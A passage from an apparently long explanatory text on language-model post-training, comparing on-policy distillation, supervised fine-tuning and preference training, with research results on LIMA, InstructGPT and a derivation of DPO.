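On-policy distillation needed about one-ninth as much computation as SFT if the teacher's responses already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher had to write them. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the result of the longer SFT from smaller runs instead of running it. The extrapolation looks reasonable, since Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same score after SFT on a dataset of similar size. The teacher in these runs was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. The table counts the larger model's computation, so it overstates the teacher's share.

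The post also quotes results from Qwen's developers. A model that scored 55.0% after SFT on a teacher's responses reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

In a more direct comparison of the two methods, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. This measures the computation needed to copy a skill that another model has already learned, so it isn't evidence that distillation can replace reinforcement learning. Copying also needed very little data, as training on 5,120 responses to a single mathematics problem brought a student close to its teacher's AIME score.

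The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the IFEval score to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

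A student model doesn't always learn more from a stronger teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student further trained with reinforcement learning. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and this teacher on three mathematics benchmarks. The other teacher had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher, but came from the same training pipeline as the student. The student did not improve with this teacher. When the researchers made JustRL-1.5B the student of the larger model, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning.

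Researchers have concluded that the teacher must reason similarly to the student and have abilities that the student's training didn't cover. The reversal experiment supports this, because the larger teacher pulled the student down to the same level as the student's own earlier version did. But these conditions are hard to check in advance, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether a teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

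Training can also fail because the student rarely writes the tokens it most needs to learn. If it gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.0001, it will write that token about once in 10,000 tries, and the updates from the other tries hardly raise that probability. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that the same limit applies when training compares the student with the teacher across the whole vocabulary, because the reverse KL still scales each token's update by the student's probability. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation, in which training stalls while much of the mismatch with the teacher remains.

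This harms factual accuracy most. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that had learned a table of made-up numbers. With the reverse KL, the student copied the step-by-step format perfectly but looked up wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. With the forward KL, it learned the values. This result agrees with the earlier experiment on unfamiliar news facts.

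Mismatched end tokens can cause more visible damage. If the student and the teacher end their responses with different tokens, training heavily penalises the student's end token without teaching the student to use the teacher's. In one batch of 200 positions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the end token accounted for about 32% of the influence that positions had on one another's updates. With further training, the student stopped ending its responses and began to repeat itself, while its probabilities still agreed closely with the teacher's. They can agree because even a strong teacher may give a high probability to another repetition once a sentence has appeared several times in a row.

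The same problem now affects the teacher, which has to judge text unlike anything it would write. Li and colleagues cut off long student responses at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 0.02 higher. They used only responses that ran past 16,000 tokens, and many of these may have been impossible to correct by then. But their training runs showed the same weakness. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per response worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, first at the ends of responses and then progressively earlier.

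Several of these failures have partial fixes. Zhang and colleagues used the forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, which raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Using the forward KL everywhere may lower accuracy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons on mathematics in which the reverse KL gave scores 2.45 points higher on average, although it also made responses much longer. Fu and colleagues compared student and teacher on several of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the one the student wrote. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score from 36.4 to 41.7, still below its teacher's 56.0.

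### What it needs that SFT does not

SFT needs only a file of responses, which can come from anyone. On-policy distillation needs a teacher that runs throughout training and provides token probabilities for text the student generates. People can't supply these probabilities, and neither can a commercial model whose provider returns only text. The training system also has to generate new responses after every update, which is slower per token than processing existing ones.

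The student and teacher should also split text into the same tokens. If they don't, the teacher may give a low probability to a piece of a word because it splits that word differently, and training then penalizes the student for text the teacher would otherwise rate as likely. Just masking the problematic special tokens raised the score of Fu and colleagues' student from 36.4 to 40.7, nearly as much as their new method did.

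The student also has to be able to write roughly what the teacher would, which usually requires some SFT first. Thinking Machines began their main mathematics experiment with SFT for this reason. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation. The fine-tuned model did better throughout than a copy that went straight to on-policy distillation. The copy had much less training in total, so part of the advantage may have come from the extra data. But the fine-tuned model also agreed with the teacher on far more of the most likely tokens from the start, and its training was stable, unlike the copy's.

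## Whether fine-tuning teaches abilities or draws them out

A few hundred demonstrations can turn a base model that rambles into one that answers a question and stops. It seems unlikely that so little training taught the model much about the world, and many researchers think SFT mainly gets a model to use abilities it already has. Others point to models that solved problems after SFT that they had never solved before.

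### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known case that SFT draws abilities out. They called their view the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its users want. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. A small set of examples is enough to change how it behaves towards users.
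3. So fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which format and style to respond in.

To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a collection of academic tasks. They varied the prompts but kept the style of the answers as uniform as they could.

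Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five leading models of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca that had the same number of parameters and was trained on 52 times as many demonstrations.

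When LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, 45% of its replies in test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 such conversations raised the share to 76%. Zhou and colleagues argue that 30 examples could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have learned to do so in pretraining. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data, and ChatGPT's ratings of the responses did not improve even with 16 times as much data.

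These results fit the idea that abilities come from pretraining, but they don't establish it. They show that a few examples are enough to produce the qualities raters notice, and raters may not notice whether a calculation is right.

### Do a few examples suffice?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, going from 100 examples to 1,000 multiplies the score by the same factor as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each further example adds less, but the curve doesn't level off. (It would have to eventually, since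 no model can score above 100%.)

They also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. With 100 examples, the models had learned nearly all they would learn about the format, but they kept making fewer mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic as the training set grew to its full size (7,500 problems for mathematics). If fine-tuning taught only format, accuracy should have stopped improving at around 100 examples.

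This is a good objection to the claim that a few examples suffice, at least when accuracy matters. It is a weaker objection to the claim that abilities come from pretraining. A model that already solves multi-step arithmetic problems 20% of the time might need thousands of examples to solve them reliably, and the curve would look the same as if it were learning arithmetic from scratch.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that preference ratings, which LIMA used for evaluation, can be a very poor measure of ability. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems. The copy trained on LIMA's data got 14.7% right and the other 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the less accurate copy 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time. On the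 multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

### The length of the shortest program

Part of the disagreement comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to replace them with a quantity. Suppose a program has access to a model's parameters θ and has to reach a score of at least δ on a task T. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that does it:

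C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a very long program without a model to call, but only a short one with a model.

Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers built programs in three ways. Some contained a prompt with a few examples, others contained training data and fine-tuned the model when run, and the rest contained a trained adapter. The researchers used the model itself to compress the prompts and data, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. Here are some of their estimates for pretrained models:

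| Model and task | Score reached | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, school mathematics | 67.6%, its best | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B, school mathematics | 58.4%, its best | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

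BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with reference translations. Without adaptation, no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% on the mathematics problems.

The measure partly reconciles LIMA with its critics, because the length depends on the target score. Olmo 3 32B needs 545 bytes to reach 72% and about 275 times as much to gain another six points. Adaptation will therefore look superficial to someone satisfied with 72%, even though gaining the last few points takes a lot more data.

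After full post-training, programs of about 10,000 bits were enough for the models to get close to their best scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training lets a short program achieve it. However, the post-training data included the training sets for both main benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled cut-off for a "short" program and no good estimate of how long a program would have to be without a model. Another difficulty is that the measure counts information but not computation. A few lines of code could have a model practise against an automatic check for a month, and the shortness of that program wouldn't show that the model had the resulting skill before it started.

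### What a model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate drawing out a capability from creating one by what the model could do in practice before the training. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Training draws out a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The limits are needed because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so without them almost no behaviour would count as new.

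Li and Liu distinguish four situations. The examples here are invented:

| Before training, the behaviour is | Example | What SFT can do |
|---|---|---|
| common | answering a question in plain prose | make it consistent |
| rare, but present in a large sample | a correct proof once in 200 tries | make it common, if the demonstrations include the rare successes |
| blocked by a series of unlikely steps | a long program that needs repeated testing | teach it, if a search, a tool or a teacher has supplied the steps |
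| out of reach | stating a number that nobody has published | nothing, unless the demonstrations contain the number |

On this account, SFT can create abilities as well as draw them out, so it is a mistake to credit only reinforcement learning with creating them. The loss function makes whatever is in the demonstrations more likely. If a stronger teacher wrote them, they may contain methods that the student would never have written, and SFT can then create a new capability. SFT cannot discover a behaviour that the demonstrations don't contain.

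Whether training seems to create an ability or draw it out depends on how many tries the model gets. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 tries before training has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 tries and is almost certain to solve it within 10,000. If training then makes the solution common, a researcher who sampled 256 responses beforehand would probably conclude that training created the ability, while one who sampled 10,000 would probably conclude that training drew it out. Li and Liu accept that the distinction is relative in this way, so a claim that training created an ability is incomplete without the number of tries.

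### Facts the model never met

To study facts that Llama-3 8B couldn't have learned in pretraining, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when its pretraining data ended. They trained the model to answer one direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Then they tested it on those questions and on follow-ups that required another step, such as who that artist's father is.

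| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Follow-ups, before and after | Follow-ups with the fact in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8%, then 65% | 12%, then 37% | 34% |
| Model first fine-tuned on multi-step questions | 32%, then 81% | 27%, then 55% | 71% |

The model could have answered the direct questions by rote, since they were in the training set. The follow-ups are better evidence, and they show that the model could use some of the new facts. SFT can therefore add knowledge, contrary to the strongest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, and 100 facts are very few compared with what a model learns then.

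Program length is a sensible measure here too. Storing a million random four-digit numbers takes about 13.3 million bits, or 1.7 megabytes, whether or not the program can call on a language model. The model doesn't shorten the program, so learning the table isn't superficial.

Teaching facts this way can also teach a model to bluff. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that this happens when a model copies a writer who knows more than it does. Suppose a demonstration names the surveyor who first measured an obscure peak. If the model already knew the name, it learns to report what it knows. If it didn't, it also learns to produce a plausible name when it doesn't know the right one. Conversely, if the writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold knowledge. The best demonstration therefore depends on what the model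 knows, which the writer usually can't tell, whether that writer is a human or a stronger model.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share of answers that the model hadn't known beforehand. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its false answers to other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar answers by then.

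This supports Schulman's prediction, though it doesn't show that his mechanism is the cause. Learning new facts might also damage the model's memory of old ones. Raghavendra and colleagues found that even after models were trained on the facts, invented details about the events were a major source of wrong answers to follow-up questions. Models first trained on multi-step questions invented less. For these models, putting the fact in the prompt also worked better than training on it, so a developer whose facts change would usually do better to have the model look them up.

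### The copies of ChatGPT

After Alpaca, many groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some thought their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Crowd workers rated the copies' responses as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of abilities such as factual knowledge and programming, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training responses covered well. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more readily than its accuracy.

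This fits the claim that abilities come from pretraining, since the copies remained about as able as their base models. But it also weakens LIMA's evidence for that claim, because LIMA's main result is based on preference ratings much like the ones that overstated the copies' abilities. The exception for well-covered tasks suggests that enough demonstrations in one area can improve accuracy there, as they did in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments.

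Bluffing may have contributed. ChatGPT had learned more facts than the small models, so many of its answers would have contained facts they lacked, which is the situation Schulman described.

Later models trained on a reasoning model's text may also learn its style without its substance. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared models with people on six reasoning tasks. Models trained this way copied the reasoning model's wordiness but lost the resemblance to human thinking found in models trained with reinforcement learning.

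### Reasoning from a thousand examples, or ten

In 2025 two groups repeated LIMA's experiment with reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) used 1,000 problems with long chains of thought, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) used about 800. Both reported large gains on competition mathematics, where correctness matters more than style. Both also started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *LIMO* proposes that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and needed only a few good examples of how to use it in long chains of reasoning.

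Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, went down to ten examples for each benchmark, and then spoiled them in various ways. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on each version and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.0% |
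| Worked solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4% |
| Solutions containing garbled text | 51.6% |
| Solutions to different problems | 46.7% |
| Correct answers without any working | 8.3% |

Ten wrong solutions can't have taught the model mathematics, so most of the gain must come from abilities it already had. Training the model to answer without showing its working made it far worse than the base model (last row), so the format of the examples matters a great deal. More data did little for this model. It averaged 65.3% on four of the benchmarks with ten examples from each source, and at most 64.2% with larger sets of up to 2,500 from each.

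But Qwen2.5-Math is an unusual base model because it answers questions without any fine-tuning. The same ten correct examples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's average score on six benchmarks only from 9.9% to 10.2%, while the version with full post-training scored 37.8%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6% to 11.2%, compared with 38.9% after full post-training. Ten examples of the format were far too few for these models. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the weaker models' lack of ability, but the scores after full post-training show that the models could improve a great deal with more training.

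A chain of thought can help even when it is incorrect, as the flawed model-written reasoning did in *Shape of Thought*. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models were trained on school mathematics solutions with 10% of the tokens in the earlier sentences shuffled. They were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean solutions, but none of their written reasoning passed a validity check. The paper notes that invalid written reasoning doesn't prove that the model does no useful reasoning internally.

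Studies of models' internals mostly suggest that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compared the internal features of models before and after SFT. Blocking the features they shared eliminated the reasoning, and the paper concludes that SFT repurposes existing abilities. The layer-by-layer comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which SFT changed mainly the final layers, also supports this view. Neither result rules out learning, because a newly learned ability could rely mostly on older ones and fail without them.

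Some of the work that Yu and colleagues survey suggests that models learn new combinations of skills. Yao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on chains of thought could combine simple skills to solve more complex problems than they had seen. But models trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, as one would expect if SFT can't supply a behaviour that the demonstrations leave out.

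### Success within many tries

If SFT only makes existing abilities more reliable, then a base model should solve the same problems as the fine-tuned model when it gets enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) call the average success rate on one try "accuracy" and pass@k for a large k, usually 256, "capability". If a model fails a problem all 256 times, they can be 95% confident that its chance of success per try is below about 1.2%.

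Accuracy and capability can move in opposite directions. A model that solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time has an average accuracy of 26% and a pass@256 above 99%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, accuracy rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from its R1 model. The copy solved more problems than the base model at every number of tries, so fine-tuning had done more than make it reliable on problems the base model could already solve. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 responses per problem from similar models and grouped those with similar wording. SFT increased the number of distinct correct solutions, which the researchers take as evidence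 that it taught new strategies. Many distinct incorrect solutions also remained after SFT, so solving more problems over many tries doesn't guarantee a higher score on a single try.

The number of distinct solutions is only rough evidence of new strategies, because the same argument worded two ways can count as two solutions. A more accurate model also produces more correct responses, which can raise the count. Greater accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because reinforcement learning made models more accurate but reduced the number of distinct correct solutions.

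Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. This probably makes base models look more capable than they are, because their answers vary more than fine-tuned models' answers do. If so, pass@k understates what SFT adds.

Kim and colleagues tested what in a teacher's responses helps a student model improve. They trained a student only on responses to problems that it could already solve in some of its attempts. This gave it the teacher's way of reasoning but, they argue, no new knowledge. The student's accuracy rose but its capability didn't, and it got worse at the hardest problems. DeepSeek's student, which was reportedly trained on 800,000 of R1's responses, improved in both accuracy and capability.

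They conclude that SFT widens the set of solvable problems only when it adds new knowledge. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the DeepSeek student may also have benefited from the number and difficulty of its examples. A fairer test would train two students on the same number of responses, of similar difficulty, and vary only whether the student could already solve the problems.

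The source of the responses mattered even when they added no new knowledge. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct responses, its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct responses from a copy trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems, accuracy rose to 74.2%. Neither set came from a larger model or one with more knowledge, so reinforcement learning must have improved how the copy used knowledge already in the base model, and SFT transferred that improvement.

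If the limit lies in what the demonstrations contain, a developer can choose ones that cover problems the model can't yet solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. The model then received a teacher's guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidated what it had learned. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models all scored higher than their base models, both on one try and within 256 tries.

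## What preferences add to demonstrations

A demonstration and a preference pair carry different information about the same prompt. Suppose a model is asked at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and it sometimes answers "About 70 °C" and sometimes "100 °C, as it does everywhere". A developer could train the model on the good answer alone, or on a judgement that the good answer is better than the bad one.

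| | Demonstration: "About 70 °C" | Pair: "About 70 °C" beats "100 °C, as it does everywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| What to write | this answer, token by token | only that this answer beats the other |
| What to avoid | everything else, good or bad | the answer with 100 °C |
| "About 160 °F" (correct) | counts as a miss | left open |
| "About 50 °C" (wrong) | counts as a miss | left open |

The last two rows matter because a model can satisfy a preference pair while favouring a response outside it. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0, and a third response 0.8, the DPO loss is already zero. SFT would keep raising the preferred response's probability towards 1. In the programming experiments of *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), SFT raised the model's confidence in the preferred response throughout training. Leaving most of the probability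 on the third response is useful if that response is "About 160 °F" and harmful if it is "About 50 °C".

A pair also carries less information than a demonstration, because choosing between two responses supplies at most one bit. If a model would have written "About 70 °C" 8% of the time, as in the earlier example, demonstrating that answer supplies about 3.6 bits, and a page-long demonstration may supply hundreds. But many of those bits concern wording, such as "About" instead of "Roughly", while the bit from a pair concerns which response is better.

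### The case for preferences

The case for adding preferences to demonstrations has three premises:

1. Judging a response is easier than writing one.
2. A comparison shows a model what to avoid.
3. The responses being judged are the model's own, so the judgements concern mistakes that it really makes.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The price difference seems small for short, general tasks. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. The saving is probably larger for expert work, where reading an answer takes much less time than the two hours needed to write it. But judging is useful only if the judge can spot what is wrong, which gets harder as the work approaches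 the limits of the judge's skill.

Judges may also reward the wrong things. A judge might prefer "What a fascinating question!" and four paragraphs on air pressure to "About 70 °C" because the first answer is longer and more flattering. In the comparison of LIMA's data with mathematics problems, GPT-4o strongly preferred the less accurate of two models, which shows how far style can outweigh correctness. InstructGPT's hedging is probably another example. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the contractors' preference for humble answers. Demonstrators can have the same faults, but preference training can exaggerate a judge's preferences, as a calculation below shows.

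There is good evidence that SFT alone doesn't teach a model what to avoid. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. This raised the probability of incorrect solutions to the same problems almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two share most of their wording. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with an SFT term added to the DPO loss, raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the incorrect ones. After one round, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 65.2% for SFT on the correct solutions alone.

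Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cast some doubt on how much the rejected responses contribute. Performance rose consistently when they improved the preferred responses, but hardly changed when they kept those fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. So a good part of what looks like learning from comparisons may be learning from good examples, which SFT could also do. The model may still need some rejected responses to learn from, even if it doesn't matter much how bad they are.

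Using the model's own responses addresses a weakness of SFT, which never shows a model its own mistakes. Developers who reuse public preference data lose this advantage, since other models wrote the responses. Using the model's own responses also limits what it can learn. If a model always answers "100 °C", no comparison between two of its answers will teach it that the boiling point is 70 °C. In a simplified analysis, Pan and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the pairs. Somebody has to supply that response first, most obviously through a demonstration.

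For tasks with a known right answer, an automatic check can replace the judge. Pang and colleagues had the model write 30 solutions to each problem, checked the final answers against the known ones, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones for training. After four rounds, accuracy had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%, while SFT on the dataset's own worked solutions reached only 63.5%. They didn't test pairs chosen by people, so the experiment compares automatic checks with demonstrations but not with judges. But a judge can't be more accurate than a correct check about whether a final answer is right, and the check takes almost no compute and isn't affected by flattery. Tasks that a program can't grade, such as giving advice about leaving a job, still need a judge.

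### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, published in 2022, combined demonstrations and preferences in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. This step needed no further human labels.

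Ranking is efficient because ranking four responses gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. For a pair with rewards r_w for the preferred response and r_l for the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one.

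The best-known result is that contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to responses from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is little evidence of what preferences add, because GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor preferences. It mostly shows that a base model makes a poor assistant. The small model also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so its training hadn't improved its knowledge.

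A fairer test compares SFT alone with SFT plus RLHF in models of the same size. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. These contractors came from the team whose rankings had trained the reward model, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. A second group, which had produced no training data, had similar preferences, but it came from the same suppliers.

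TruthfulQA gives evidence that doesn't depend on the contractors' taste. These are the shares of answers from the 175-billion-parameter models that were both true and informative:

| Model | Ordinary question | Told to reply "I have no comment" unless certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 23% |
| SFT alone | 27% | 26% |
| SFT plus RLHF | 75% | 38% |
| SFT plus RLHF, with pretraining text mixed in | 69% | 49% |

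RLHF made a large difference here and SFT made almost none. RLHF's advantage shrank with the cautious instruction because the RLHF models declined to answer more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the last step because RLHF had lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation. This recovered most of the loss without much effect on the contractors' preferences. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

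The comparison doesn't show that money is better spent on preferences than on demonstrations. The RLHF model benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the SFT model never used, and the researchers didn't report what spending the same money on more demonstrations would have achieved.

### The penalised reward and the four jobs of the SFT model

Reinforcement learning in InstructGPT did not simply maximise the reward. Leaving aside the pretraining text, it maximised

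E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model under training, r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over the responses that π generates. The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. If the model becomes 100 times as likely as the reference to generate a response, the penalty subtracts β log 100, or 4.6β, from that response's reward. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the deduction is 0.09.

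Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, so a model that strays too far may find bad responses that score well. Second, the penalty keeps responses varied, whereas a model trained only to maximise reward would settle on the single highest-scoring response. A larger penalty doesn't fix every side effect, though. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, scores on public tests still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply.

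The SFT model can do four jobs in this procedure:

| Job | Why the SFT model suits it | What InstructGPT used |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | it already answers prompts, so some of its responses are worth reinforcing | a separate SFT run of two epochs, with 10% pretraining text |
| Reference model | staying close to it keeps responses sensible | the same two-epoch model |
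| Source of responses to judge | judges see the mistakes that need correcting | mostly SFT models, plus some models already trained with RLHF |
| Initial weights of the reward model | it can already read a prompt and response, and needs only a new last layer that outputs one score | a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets |

The textbook version uses one model in all four roles, but OpenAI divided them among several. The reward model's initial weights seem to matter least, since Ouyang and colleagues got similar results starting from GPT-3 or the SFT model. If the preference pairs come from an unknown source, Rafailov and colleagues suggest making a reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses.

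### From the penalised reward to DPO

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a lot of sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can optimize the same objective without either.

**Find the best possible model.** For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

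β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. The divergence is a reverse KL because it averages over responses generated by the model being trained.

**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

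r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every possible response.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, assumes that a judge prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z term, so it cancels in the difference.

**Fit the model to the judgements.** Put the model under training, π, in place of π* and maximise the probability of the judges' actual choices. The loss for one pair is

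L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

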